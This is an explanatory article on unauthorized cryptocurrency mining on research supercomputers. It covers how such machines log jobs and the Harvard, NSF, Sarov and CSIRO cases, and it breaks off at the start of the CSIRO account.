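# Unauthorized cryptocurrency mining on institutional supercomputers and how it was detected

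## How shared supercomputers record their work, and what mining asks of them

Since 2014, staff, researchers and intruders have repeatedly run cryptocurrency-mining programs on supercomputers that belong to universities, government laboratories and research agencies. In a March 2014 report to Congress, the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation described a researcher who used over $150,000 worth of computing time at two universities to make bitcoins worth between $8,000 and $10,000. Such mining wastes research money and leaves less computing time for other users.

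Detecting unauthorized mining depends on what the machine records and who looks at the records. A supercomputer is made of many fairly ordinary computers, called nodes, connected by a fast network. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, describes a typical node of 2020 as having two 24-core processors and 192 gigabytes of memory. A core is a processing unit that can run a program by itself. Balena, the machine at Davenport's university, Bath, had 3,000 cores, cost £1.2 million and served 400 users, half of them students. ARCHER, the British national machine in Edinburgh, had 120,000 cores and cost £43 million. Hundreds of people who may never meet share such a machine, each with a legitimate reason to run heavy computations on it.

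### One job and the records it leaves

A chemist who wants to simulate a molecule on four of these nodes for twelve hours first connects to the login node, the computer that users reach from outside. It records her account name, the time and the address she connected from. Many users log in with an SSH key, a file that replaces a typed password. Davenport points out that an administrator holds only the public half of the key and cannot tell whether the user has protected the private half, or even which computer it is on. A login record therefore identifies an account, and someone using a stolen key looks the same in it as the owner.

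Login nodes have little computing power to spare, since everyone uses them at once to edit files and prepare work. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) warn in *High-Performance Computing Security*, a guide for the US standards institute NIST, that users on login nodes can see the commands others type and the jobs they submit. Their concern is privacy, but this visibility also means that an ordinary user can spot an unusual job.

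The chemist then writes a short script that names her program, the number of nodes, the time she needs and the project to be charged. She submits it to the job scheduler, the software that queues users' programs and assigns them to nodes. The scheduler runs on separate management computers that only administrators may log in to, and ordinary users reach it through a few fixed commands. When her job ends, the scheduler adds an entry to its accounting log. One widely used scheduler is Slurm. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for the command that displays Slurm's log, lists what an entry can contain: the user, the account charged, the nodes, the start and end times, the bytes read from and written to disk, and the energy consumed. The log also gives the job's CPU time, which is the elapsed time multiplied by the number of processors. If Slurm counts each core as one processor, the chemist's job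 used 4 × 48 × 12 = 2,304 core-hours.

That number measures what she reserved. If her program had hung after five minutes and sat idle, the CPU time would have been the same, and an administrator would have to check a separate field for the time the processors spent working. The log has other gaps. The user chooses the job's name, and Slurm saves the script only if the site has turned that option on. The energy figure is accurate only when the job had its nodes to itself, and on some systems missing measurements appear as zeros. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), a paper on recognising programs by their power use, adds that schedulers' logs often identify a program only by a name such as "a.out", the default output name for many compilers. From such an entry, an administrator can see how much somebody computed but learn almost nothing about what the program did.

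Evidence about the computation itself has to come from the compute nodes while the job runs. Telemetry means continuous measurements of processor load, memory use, network traffic, temperature and power. Some of it comes from hardware that works independently of the node's operating system and travels over a management network that users cannot reach, so a user without administrator rights would find that part hard to falsify. But detailed measurement slows the machine down, as *Catch Me If You Can* notes, and supercomputers are bought for speed. The public draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025; final version 2026) makes the same trade-off. It advises sites to log in most detail on the management computers, then on the login side, then on storage, and in least detail on the compute nodes. This is sensible against intruders who want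 control of the machine, but it leaves the least detailed security logs where a mining job would run. Detection there has to rely on telemetry that the site gathers for other purposes, such as finding badly written programs.

The simulation reads its input from the machine's own storage and writes its results back there. Compute nodes sit on a private network, so a program that does need the internet often has to connect through a gateway or proxy. Equipment there can keep a flow record of the outbound traffic, showing which machine connected to which address, when, and how many bytes went each way. Finally, the site deducts the 2,304 core-hours from the project's allocation, the computing time it was granted. That is less than a quarter of one per cent of an allocation of a million core-hours.

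No single person normally looks at all of this. The usual division is roughly as follows, though sites differ.

| Record | What it contains | Who usually sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Login record | Account, time, address of origin | System administrators, security team |
| Accounting log | User, project, nodes, duration, sometimes disk traffic and energy | System administrators for all jobs; user support at many sites; users for their own jobs |
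| Telemetry | Load, memory, network, power, minute by minute | System administrators and performance specialists |
| Network flow | Addresses, times and volumes of outside connections | Security or network team |
| Bill against the allocation | Core-hours used and remaining | Project leader, and the office that grants the time |

During the 2020 intrusion at Bath, the system administrator and the research software engineer reported to the supercomputer's manager. The university's IT security manager worked in a separate branch, and the two branches shared no manager below the deputy director. Under that arrangement, security staff who see an unfamiliar outside connection may not know which job made it, and the supercomputer staff who can look up the job have no reason to do so. The 2024 guide by Guo and colleagues describes one remedy, in which the site collects logs centrally and forwards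 the relevant ones to the system that the security team uses to search for incidents.

The project leader gets the least technical of the records, a number of hours, but is the only person in the table who knows what the project is supposed to be computing.

Under the 2025 draft, ordinary users may access only the compute nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them. A miner with a normal account must therefore either submit a job, which leaves an entry in the accounting log, or run the mining program on the login node, where it slows everyone down. Someone with administrator rights can avoid the log by starting programs directly on the compute nodes. The draft advises administrators not to run ordinary computing jobs under their privileged accounts, but this is only a policy, and the same people usually maintain the logs.

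### Proof of work, pools and the choice of coin

A cryptocurrency is a ledger of payments that many computers keep in agreement without a bank. New payments enter the ledger in batches called blocks, and whoever completes the next block receives newly created coins. To complete a block, a miner must find a number that, combined with the block's contents, produces an acceptable hash. A hash function turns any input into a string of bits of fixed length (256 bits in Bitcoin), and even a tiny change to the input produces a completely different string. There is no known faster way to find an acceptable hash than to try one number after another. Miners call this guessing proof of work because an acceptable hash is evidence that somebody did the work, and anyone can check it with a single calculation.

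Suppose that a valid hash must begin with 20 zero bits. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each guess has a 1 in 2^20 chance of success, and a miner needs 2^20 (1,048,576) guesses on average. A core that makes a million guesses a second takes about one second. Each additional zero bit doubles the work, so for 40 zero bits the same core needs about 1.1 trillion guesses on average, which takes nearly 13 days. The actual number of guesses varies widely. After the average number, a miner still has a 37 per cent chance of having found nothing, in which case the expected number of guesses remaining is the same as at the start.

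Each guess is independent, so ten thousand cores can guess ten thousand times as fast as one without exchanging data. A miner can also stop the program at any moment and lose nothing, because there is no partial result to save. Few scientific programs work this way. In a weather model, nodes have to exchange data about the state of the air at every time step, and users regularly save the model's state to disk in case a node fails.

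Miners join pools because the wait for a block is long and uncertain. A pool is a server that divides the guessing among many computers and splits the reward. To measure each member's contribution, the pool's operator also sets an easier target. If the real target is 40 zero bits, the operator might pay for every hash with at least 20. The core in the example finds such a hash, called a share, about once a second and sends it to the pool. About one share in a million also meets the 40-bit target and earns the reward for the whole pool. Operators normally adjust the easier target so that each member sends a share every few seconds or minutes, which gives miners a small, steady income. The mining program must therefore stay in contact with an outside server for as long as it runs.

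Bitcoin mining repeats one short calculation, and manufacturers have built chips that do nothing else. *US Government Bans Professor for Mining Bitcoin with A Supercomputer*, a mid-2014 article by Alexander and Cohen that reprints the inspector general's account, describes a mining machine then sold for about $6,000 that made at least 3 trillion guesses a second on some 4,500 watts. A general-purpose processor cannot compete with that. Other coins use hash functions that need a good deal of memory for each guess. Custom chips gain less on these because much of the time is spent moving data in and out of memory, which ordinary computers already do well. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), where HPC refers to a processor's performance counters and not to supercomputers, describes Bitcoin mining as processor-bound and Monero mining as memory-bound. Monero's developers have deliberately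 tried to keep ordinary processors competitive. Dogecoin, which appeared in December 2013, also uses a hash function that needs a lot of memory, and in its first months hardly anyone could buy special chips for it. A member of Harvard University who set up a mining operation on a research network in February 2014 chose Dogecoin. Choosing such a coin is only a tendency, since the NSF researcher mined bitcoins.

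### Why miners use a machine that is bad at mining

Alexander and Cohen asked Michael Taylor, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, how much Sequoia, then one of the fastest supercomputers in the world, could earn by mining Bitcoin. He estimated about $40 a day. The machine drew 8 megawatts, as much as 4,000 homes, and its electricity cost roughly $9 million a year, or nearly $25,000 a day, according to the article. On those figures, the owner would spend about $600 on power for every dollar of Bitcoin mined. Taylor also estimated that the world's Bitcoin miners had 58,600 times Sequoia's capacity combined, up from 4,500 times in December 2013, so the return was falling month by month.

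Mining on a supercomputer can be profitable for a user because she does not pay for the electricity or the hardware. Alexander and Cohen infer that the NSF researcher most likely picked supercomputers because he had access to them and somebody else paid for the power. The inspector general gave no motive beyond the researcher's claim that he was running tests. The inference is consistent with the figures, though. He used $150,000 of computing to mine at most $10,000 of coins, so every dollar he made cost the public at least $15. Mining also takes little effort, since the user installs a program and enters the address of a pool.

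Miners who use a shared supercomputer don't pay for electricity, the usual limit on mining, so the remaining limit is the risk of getting caught. Each core-hour earns so little that they must use a great many to make a worthwhile sum, which increases the risk because every accounting log records core-hours.

### What mining looks like from outside

A mining job keeps its processors at full load for as long as it runs. It reads and writes almost nothing on disk, and if it runs on several nodes, the fast links between them stay nearly idle. Each node, or one machine acting for all of them, sends short messages to a mining pool at fairly regular intervals. How useful each of these traces is for detecting mining depends on what the supercomputer's other users are doing.

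Full load is the weakest sign of mining on a supercomputer. Security Magazine notes that at companies renting cloud computing, staff may not realise that a new job using 90 per cent of the processors for days is unauthorized until costs rise or capacity runs short. Most company servers are idle much of the time, so such a job at least differs from normal use. Supercomputers are bought to run at full load for days, and their support staff look for jobs that leave processors idle. Power use is a weak sign for the same reason. Alexander and Cohen suggest that the NSF researcher would have found it difficult to hide the electricity his mining consumed. That would be true on a quiet machine, but on a busy one other people's jobs would have drawn much of that power anyway.

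Idle disks and network links are stronger evidence of mining when the job is large. Someone who requests a hundred nodes and never uses the network between them has reserved the most expensive part of the machine without using it. There can be innocent reasons for this, such as running the same small simulation ten thousand times with different starting values, and such work is too common for an administrator to treat every case as suspicious. Memory use is not a reliable sign either, because it depends on the coin being mined.

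The instructions a processor executes offer a more specific trace. Mining programs often rely on particular optimized instructions that other supercomputer programs seldom use, according to RWTH Aachen's *Misuse*, an entry in a wiki on problem jobs. It proposes adding up the counts of those instructions for each job and raising an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Because legitimate software may use the same instructions, it suggests keeping a list of exempt users and programs. It leaves open how a site would collect the counts. Research groups have built more elaborate recognition systems, partly to detect mining, and their accuracy varies considerably with the test. *Catch Me If You Can* mentions the NSF case as a reason for its work, and the references of *SIREN* (2025), a paper on identifying software on supercomputers, include a February 2018 news report about Russian nuclear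 engineers caught mining on a laboratory machine.

Traffic to a pool is the trace of mining that scientific work is least likely to produce, since a simulation has no reason to contact a mining server every few seconds. Nexus SecOps' *Cryptojacking & Resource Abuse Response Playbook*, an anonymous checklist for security teams, advises raising an alarm on outbound connections to known pool addresses and on Stratum, the protocol that most mining programs use to talk to pools. It also lists a few network ports that Stratum commonly uses. The messages are tiny next to the data that scientists move every day, so they would not show up in a graph of total traffic, and the security team has to search by address or protocol. A careful miner can route the messages through their own computer elsewhere, and then the flow record shows only that a compute node keeps contacting an unfamiliar address for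 as long as the job lasts.

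## Two American university cases of 2014

In the first half of 2014, the press reported on two people who had mined cryptocurrency on American research machines where they held valid accounts. A member of Harvard University mined Dogecoin on a cluster called Odyssey, and a researcher mined bitcoins on two supercomputers funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that supports much American academic research. Nearly all the Harvard stories trace back to a single email. The NSF's inspector general, whose office investigates misuse of the agency's money, produced a short file on the other case. That file contains the only official account of how either miner was detected.

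### Harvard's Odyssey cluster

Nextgov's *Harvard supercomputer exploited to mine Dogecoin* (2014) reports that James Cuff, Harvard's assistant dean for research computing, emailed users of the Odyssey cluster about the mining on 14 February 2014. He wrote that someone had set up a Dogecoin operation on the cluster, "consuming significant resources in order to participate in a mining contest". That person had permanently lost access to all of Harvard's research computing facilities. Most of what other outlets repeated comes from *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation*, a story based on this email in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson. It is unclear what Cuff meant by a contest, but he may have meant the race between miners to complete the next block.

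The timing suggests a motive. Dogecoin's rules cut the reward for mining once miners had produced half of all the coins, a step known as halving. The coin had reached that point by the week of Cuff's email. Timothy Peterson, a Harvard postdoctoral fellow who invested in Dogecoin, told the Crimson that the price was expected to double shortly afterwards. Anyone with free computing therefore had reason to mine hard just before the halving, because the reward was still larger and the coins might soon be worth twice as much.

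The price rose less than expected. Peterson guessed that many days of mining on Odyssey could have brought in hundreds of dollars, perhaps thousands. At the Crimson's price of $0.0012 a coin, $1,000 would have meant more than 800,000 coins. It is not publicly known how many coins were mined or when the mining began.

Odyssey was not especially well suited to mining. insideHPC's *Harvard Supercomputer Highjacked to Mine Cryptocurrency* (2014) and several other reports put it at 14,000 cores. According to Sardesai's *Harvard Student Uses 14,000-Core Supercomputer to Mine Dogecoin*, the cluster could make at most about 20 million guesses a second, which 13 graphics cards could match. David Simmons-Duffin, a physicist with a Harvard doctorate, told the Crimson that each of its processors was not much more powerful than a laptop's. Odyssey was attractive because Harvard paid the costs. John Lo,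 a student who had mined bitcoins, told the newspaper that it would take "quite some time" to turn a profit with one's own equipment.

Published explanations of how Harvard found the miner differ. The Crimson gave none, and Cuff and several of his colleagues declined to comment. WIRED's *Harvard researcher caught mining dogecoins. Much regret. Many discipline* attributes the discovery to non-stop processor load, which "eventually got noticed". It names no source for this, and its reporter could not reach Cuff. The explanation seems to be a weak inference from how mining works, since supercomputers normally run at full load.

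Softpedia's *The individual behind the mining operation has been banned from research facilities* (2014) draws on a copy of Cuff's email posted on Reddit. According to the article, Cuff said that staff did not examine the code people ran on the cluster, and that they noticed the mining while investigating "unexpected behavior".

In a more specific version of the story, another user noticed an anomaly in a set of nodes. The Crimson, WIRED and Softpedia do not mention this user. The detail most likely comes from a passage of Cuff's email that they left out, since the email is the only first-hand statement from Harvard that any of them had. It is unconfirmed but plausible, because users of a shared cluster can often see one another's jobs, and it would fit Softpedia's account if staff were following up a complaint. The claim that staff found a miner while looking into odd behaviour is better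 supported, but even that depends on one outlet's paraphrase of a copied email. It is not known what the behaviour was or which record showed it.

News reports also differed on who the miner was. The Crimson called the person "a member of the Harvard community", WIRED a researcher, and IBTimes UK's *Harvard University Student Caught Abusing 14,000-Core Supercomputer to Mine Dogecoins* a student, although the passages of the email that IBTimes UK quoted do not identify the person as one. The miner already had access, which Harvard withdrew as a penalty. No report describes a stolen password or any attempt at concealment, though headlines about a hijacked supercomputer suggest a break-in.

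### The researcher on two NSF-funded supercomputers

The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for March 2014 describes the second case, in which a researcher used more than $150,000 of computing to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. He got back 5 to 7 cents for each dollar of computing. The office's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021) puts the total at about 78 bitcoins and the cost at more than $152,000. Each coin took about $1,950 of computing to mine and was worth $103 to $128 by the office's valuation. The office did not date that valuation, and bitcoin's price swung widely in those years, so the return would be different on another date.

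Neither document states how long he mined, but the cost gives a rough idea of the scale. At an assumed price of five cents per core-hour, $152,000 would pay for about three million core-hours, enough to run every core of Balena, Bath's 3,000-core machine, for six weeks.

The semiannual reports do not explain how anyone noticed him. In March 2014 the office wrote only that it had "received reports" of the abuse. Its September 2014 report adds nothing on this point, and the March 2015 report does not mention the case. The closeout memo provides most of the missing explanation.

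One weekend, one of the two supercomputing centres noticed unusual activity in the researcher's account, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. Supercomputers run jobs all weekend, so the connection was probably more suspicious than the timing. Staff cut it off and began checking whether someone had taken over the account. They also contacted the researcher, who said he had started the processes himself as part of his research. His reply ruled out a stolen account, the only explanation that could have cleared him.

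The centre then determined that the processes were mining bitcoins and alerted the other NSF supercomputing centres, which began checking his recent activity. One of them found bitcoin mining under his account too. The two centres notified his home institution, which investigated its own machines and found that he had also used them to mine Litecoin, a different currency. Only the first centre is on record as having detected anything without being alerted. The memo does not explain whether a person or an automatic alarm first noticed the foreign connection.

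Press accounts differ from the file on several points. CoinDesk's *US Government Bans Researcher for Supercomputer Bitcoin Mining* (2014) said the researcher was affiliated with both universities, whereas the memo treats his home institution as separate from both centres. The headline of Alexander and Cohen's article called him a professor, but the inspector general's office called him only a researcher or a user. The year attached to the case may also be misleading, because if the first four digits of the case number, A13060073, stand for a year and a month, the office opened its file in June 2013, more than half a year before the Harvard incident.

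### How far he tried to hide

Citing both universities' reports, the inspector general's office wrote in its March 2014 report that the researcher "may have taken steps to conceal his activities". The universities had noted that he connected remotely and reached one of the supercomputers through a mirror site in Europe.

Remote access is poor evidence that he was trying to hide. Everyone who uses a supercomputer in another state connects remotely, and the second centre traced his sessions to his own home and office computers, which someone hiding would have avoided.

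The mirror site is harder to explain innocently. A mirror is normally a copy of a website or server kept elsewhere, but here the term seems to mean a machine in Europe that relayed his connection, so that the login record would show a European address instead of his own. This could disguise his location, but he could still be identified by his account name in the login record and the accounting log.

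The European mirror may have been the foreign connection that the first centre noticed. But the memo does not identify the foreign site, which could equally have been a mining pool, and the March 2014 report does not specify which of the two supercomputers he reached through the mirror. If the mirror was the foreign site, his attempt to hide gave him away, because an American researcher's account with an open link to Europe looks like a stolen one.

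### "I was testing"

According to the memo, the researcher told the first centre in his defence that the processes were part of his research. According to the March 2014 report, he claimed to have been conducting tests on the computers. These could be two summaries of one statement, or he could have changed his story.

A user can plausibly pass off mining on a supercomputer as testing. Researchers regularly run trial jobs to see whether a program works or how much faster it runs on more nodes, then discard the output. Nobody expects a publication from a test, and administrators cannot prove from the accounting log alone that a job was not a test.

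Neither university had authorized him to run such tests, so the mining was unauthorized use even if his explanation was true. The first centre had also looked at what the processes were doing, and mining did not fit his description of research. There are other reasons to doubt his explanation, although the inspector general's office did not give them in its published accounts. Testing a mining program would take minutes or hours. It would not require $150,000 worth of computing at two centres, or mining a second currency on a third institution's machines.

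Cuff's email would have ruled out the same excuse at Harvard. Softpedia quotes him as forbidding any non-scientific use of shared resources, whether it "results or does not actually result in personal gain". A miner could not defend himself by saying that he was only trying something out or that he made no money, because staff would only have to decide whether the job had a scientific purpose. Someone could still present mining as science, for instance as a study of hash functions. Requiring prior authorization is stricter, because a researcher who has it can name the person who approved the work.

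### What a valid account changed

The researcher's valid account seems to have made him harder to prosecute. In September 2014 the NSF Office of Inspector General reported that there was not enough evidence to establish criminal intent. The closeout memo gives a slightly different reason, insufficient evidence of unauthorized access. Both would be easier to prove against an outsider with a stolen password. The researcher was allowed to use both machines, and the dispute was about what he used them for. The office still concluded that no user of either centre was allowed to mine cryptocurrency.

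That left administrative penalties, which ended up milder than the headlines suggested. NSF first suspended him government-wide, temporarily excluding him from federal awards while the investigation continued. CoinDesk reported this as a blacklisting. In September 2014 the inspector general's office recommended debarment, which would exclude him for three years. It also wanted NSF to recover the cost of the computing and to treat the bitcoins as program income (earnings from grant-funded work), to be collected once they had been converted. NSF issued a notice of proposed debarment but later settled with him for a voluntary exclusion and community service. The memo does not mention any repayment or give the length of the exclusion.

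Harvard dealt with its miner faster and with less process. Cuff announced the permanent ban within days of the halving, and no outside investigation is on record. For a student or researcher who depends on the cluster, losing access could be a heavier penalty than community service. But the ban covered only Harvard's facilities, so it would not have stopped the same person from using a machine elsewhere. The NSF centres warned one another, and without that warning the second centre might have kept running the researcher's jobs.

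Both NSF centres froze the accounts of the researcher's entire research group, so colleagues who may have known nothing about the mining also lost access. He had used computing time allocated to NSF-funded projects, and nothing in the inspector general's published account suggests that the leaders of those projects asked about the missing hours.

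## The Sarov nuclear centre, 2017 to 2019

Both American miners used machines that any account holder could reach over the internet. In 2017, three employees of a Russian nuclear weapons institute mined cryptocurrency at a site that forbade staff to connect its computers to the internet. According to the court that convicted them in 2019, they mined for months, and not on a supercomputer. This differs from the story that spread around the world in February 2018, in which engineers connected a supercomputer to the internet and security staff noticed at once.

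### The institute and its announcement

The All-Russian Research Institute of Experimental Physics, part of the Russian state nuclear corporation Rosatom, is in Sarov, a closed city about 400 kilometres from Moscow. Visitors need the government's permission to enter, Morris (2018) writes in *Russia Arrests Nuclear Scientists Who Used a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin*. The Soviet Union developed its first atomic bomb at the institute, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov worked there for 20 years, according to Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018). Gizmodo Australia, citing the BBC, put the workforce at about 20,000 and the speed of the institute's supercomputer at one petaflop, or a quadrillion operations a second. The institute kept its supercomputers on a network with no connection to the internet, according to The Moscow Times'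 *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab*.

On Friday 9 February 2018, the institute reported an unauthorized attempt to use its equipment for personal needs, "including so-called mining". The announcement did not give the date of the incident or the number of people involved. The institute's press service credited its security department with stopping the attempt, according to YUST's *Bitcoin minings the Nuclear physics* (2018), a law firm's summary of a story in the newspaper Kommersant.

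The institute's spokeswoman, Tatyana Zalesskaya, told the news agency Interfax that large companies had recently seen similar attempts and that the institute would suppress them severely. Lettera35's *Estrazione Bitcoin* (2018) also quotes her as saying that such mining has no technical future. Because the institute was trying to deter other employees, it had a reason to describe the mining as an attempt its staff had stopped, even if the miners had been at work for months.

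### The alarm in the 2018 reports

Press reports describe an alarm that the institute's published statements do not mention. ForkLog's *Nuclear Scientists Arrested in Russia for ‘Bitcoin Mining Plot’* reports that the security department received an alert once the scientists tried to connect the supercomputer. Morris, retelling a BBC report, writes that they "tripped a warning" by going online. Nextgov says they were "caught red-handed" after making the connection. The most dramatic version is in *Krievijas FDD aiztur zinātniekus par centieniem ar superdatoru iegūt bitkoinus*, from the Latvian news site Delfi, according to which warning systems went off and security staff immediately arrived to detain the miners.

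None of these articles names anyone who described the alarm. They may all go back to one report, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. For the next step, the handover of the scientists to the Federal Security Service (FSB), ForkLog cites Mash, a Telegram news channel. Mash was not reliable on this case. Meduza's *The dangers of mining cryptocurrency at work* repeats Mash's claim that two engineers faced treason charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison, but the convictions reported in 2019 were all for computer crimes.

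### The court's account

In October 2019 the court's press service told journalists that Andrei Rybkin, an employee of the institute, had mined with two colleagues from May 2017, using unused work computers through the institute's local network, according to Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies*. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019) reports, based on court materials cited by Interfax, that the men mined from May to September 2017, mostly at night.

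The fullest description of the method is in *Преступления, связанные с обращением криптовалют* ("Crimes Related to Cryptocurrencies") by the Russian legal scholars Russkevich and Malygin (2021). They summarise the Sarov court's verdict of 17 September 2019 on a defendant they call "B.", who is almost certainly Denis Baykov, whom the same court convicted that day.

B. knew that the institute banned connecting its internal network to the internet and running software that an institute commission had not approved. He joined several of its servers into one mining machine and attached a GSM modem, which goes online through the mobile phone network. He then downloaded a mining program and eth-proxy, which fetched work from a mining pool and sent back the servers' results. For several weeks, mostly at night, he started the mining from inside the institute's building. His accomplices supervised him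 throughout, which may explain why he later received the lightest sentence.

| | Press reports of February 2018 | Accounts based on the court, 2019 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | The institute's supercomputer | Unused work computers; servers joined together |
| Route to the internet | A connection from the supercomputer | A mobile phone modem |
| Duration | Caught on connecting | May to September 2017, with B. mining for several weeks |
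| What alerted security | An alarm | Not explained |

### Which parts are established

If the court's dates are right, the mining went on for weeks, so the claim that security noticed at once is wrong. A defence lawyer, Alexei Kovalyov, also contradicted it. He told the television channel RT that "they were not detained on the first day they began to mine", as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019). He added that they had made some bitcoins before anyone caught them. His statement carries some weight because lawyers don't usually volunteer that their clients offended for longer than the public thought.

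Neither the court's press service, as reported by Meduza and The Moscow Times, nor Russkevich and Malygin's summary of the verdict explains what alerted the security department. The connection may still have exposed the men, but much later than the press supposed, if an alarm that had failed to go off all summer did so in September. It is just as possible that a colleague heard servers running at night, or that a routine inspection or a tip exposed them. The closest available date for the discovery is September 2017, when the mining ended, but the men could also have stopped by choice and come under suspicion later.

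It is less clear whether they used the supercomputer. The 2018 reports all said they did. The Moscow Times still mentioned a supercomputer in its two October 2019 reports, one of which appears to attribute this to the court's press service. A headline from the same month on *Росатом*, a page that collects stories about the company on the Russian technology site CNews, also described Rybkin as going to prison for mining on one. But the verdict, as Russkevich and Malygin summarise it, mentions only servers. "Unused work computers" would also be an odd description of a machine that an institute buys for weapons calculations. A supercomputer is built from servers, so both descriptions could be true, but it is more likely that the men used ordinary servers and that reporters kept writing about the better-known supercomputer.

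It is also doubtful that the men mined bitcoin. Taylor's estimate of $40 a day in 2014 was for Sequoia, a machine of about 17 petaflops. At that rate a one-petaflop machine would have earned a little over $2 a day, and by 2017 far more special-purpose chips were competing for the same coins. The name eth-proxy points to ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, which people could still mine profitably on graphics cards at the time. Russkevich and Malygin don't name the coin. Kovalyov spoke of bitcoins, but he may have used the word loosely, or the men may have mined ether and exchanged it for bitcoin.

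### Why a miner cannot work offline

A physics simulation can run for a month on a machine with no outside connection because the program and its data are already there, but mining needs a connection because every block includes the hash of the block before it. Once anyone in the world completes a block, all other miners need its hash to start guessing for the next one, and further guesses based on the previous hash are worthless.

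If an engineer copied the latest Bitcoin data onto a memory stick and carried it to an isolated machine, the data would soon be out of date. Miners complete a Bitcoin block every ten minutes on average, at random intervals, so the chance that the data is still current after t minutes is e^(−t/10). That is 37 per cent after ten minutes and about a quarter of one per cent after an hour. Ethereum was much faster. With an average interval of 30 seconds, the chance would be less than 2 per cent after two minutes. Even if the isolated machine found an acceptable hash in time, the engineer would have to carry it back out before another miner completed the same block.

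A miner who joins a pool still needs a constant connection, because the pool sends out new work whenever anyone completes a block and normally pays little or nothing for shares that arrive late. The miner is therefore exposed for longer than a spy, who can copy documents in a few minutes and walk out with them.

Mining works over a slow link. A miner that sends a 200-byte message every ten seconds uploads less than 2 megabytes a day, which any mobile phone connection can handle. Because eth-proxy collected the results of all the servers, one modem was enough for the whole group.

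On a university network, the security team has to pick out a mining pool's address from thousands of legitimate connections. Staff on a fully isolated network don't need a list of pools or any way to recognise mining, because any connection to the internet is a breach. Checking for such connections would not reveal a secret state programme that needs no outside server.

### How the link could stay hidden

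Isolating a network exposes a miner only if someone checks that the network is still isolated. A modem on the mobile network bypasses the institute's own network equipment, so it would not appear in the flow records described earlier, and the security department would have had to find it another way. Software on the servers can report a newly attached device. Radio receivers can pick up a phone signal in a building where nobody should be transmitting, especially at night. A badly configured miner can also be detected on the internal network if it repeatedly requests the address of a pool that the network cannot reach. It is not known whether Sarov used any of these methods in 2017, and if it did, they apparently failed to detect the modem for weeks.

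The men worked at night, when fewer colleagues were around and nobody else needed the servers. But an unused server should be doing almost nothing, so one that runs at full load until morning is easy to spot for anyone who checks its processor load or power use. If the court's description of the computers is right, full load was a much stronger sign of misuse on these machines than on a busy supercomputer, and the miners went unnoticed mainly because nobody was checking.

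Kovalyov also said that his clients had written special software to avoid detection, but The Moscow Times did not report how it worked. The court convicted Rybkin of spreading a harmful program, which English-language reports called a virus. The Russian offence also covers software designed to disable security measures, so the "virus" may have been the software Kovalyov described. This is a guess, but a miner would benefit from hiding the modem or the load from monitoring, while infecting other people's computers would mainly draw attention.

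### From the security department to the court

According to the institute, its own security department acted first. Lettera35 reports that the institute then filed a criminal complaint against the employees. The FSB detained two engineers, according to a Kommersant story summarised by YUST. The FSB's press centre did not answer when The Moscow Times called in February 2018, so the account of the FSB's role comes from the Russian press. Two suspects were mentioned in the first reports, but the court convicted three men, which suggests that investigators identified the third later or that the early count was wrong.

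Lawyers were unsure at first which crime the miners had committed. Igor Pastukhov, a lawyer at YUST, told Kommersant that Russian law did not punish mining as such. He suggested that prosecutors could charge the engineers with causing damage by abuse of trust, which carries up to five years in prison, or use a law on critical computer systems that the Russian parliament had passed in July 2017, which carries up to six. In the verdicts reported in 2019, the court instead relied on older computer-crime provisions, including one against breaking the rules for operating computer systems. Russkevich and Malygin argue that this is the right provision for employees who mine on their employer's machines.

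The Sarov prosecutors did not face the difficulty that the NSF researcher's valid accounts had caused the American investigators, because they could point to an explicit ban on internet connections, which the miners knew about and broke. In Rybkin's case, the court added a conviction for illegal access, although he worked at the institute. According to Meduza, he was charged with using his professional position to gain that access.

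Baykov received a fine of 450,000 roubles, about $7,000. The Moscow Times, citing the court's website, reports that he was convicted of both illegal access and breaking the operating rules, while Russkevich and Malygin give only the second offence. Andrei Shatokhin received a four-year suspended sentence in mid-October 2019, and Meduza reports that he also received a fine.

Rybkin was the only one of the three to go to prison. The court also fined him 200,000 roubles, about $3,100. Meduza gives his prison term as three years and The Moscow Times as three years and three months, though both rely on Interfax. The longer figure is better supported, because The Moscow Times quotes a court spokesperson, who explained that the term covered "the totality of crimes". Meduza may have rounded the figure or reported the term for one of the offences before the court added the others.

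The damage estimate of more than a million roubles was the cost of recertifying the institute's internal network, not the value of the stolen computing time. Russkevich and Malygin give the exact sum as 1,140,157 roubles and 10 kopecks, or about $17,700 at the time. The network had been certified as meeting security requirements, and the modem and unapproved software broke the conditions of that certificate. The NSF's inspector general, by contrast, had counted the value of the computing time.

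The Russian method of counting damage helped the prosecution. Under Russian law, breaking the operating rules is a crime only if it causes serious harm such as large damage, and the threshold for large damage is one million roubles. The certification bill was about 14 per cent above that threshold. The electricity that a few servers used on summer nights would have cost far less, so without the bill the charge against Baykov might have failed.

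## Two Australian government cases of 2018

In February 2018, Australia's national science agency, the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), discovered that a contractor was mining cryptocurrency on two of its supercomputers. At the end of the same month, federal police searched the Melbourne headquarters of the Bureau of Meteorology, the national weather service, because they suspected two of its IT staff of mining at work. The CSIRO contractor pleaded guilty, so police and court reporters have described his case in some detail. Much less is public about the Bureau case.

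### A new contractor at CSIRO

CSIRO hired Jonathan Khoo in January 2018 to archive data and support software, and he had access to its servers and supercomputers for that work. Information Age reports that he worked at CSIRO's Marsfield site. He began mining cryptocurrency almost immediately.

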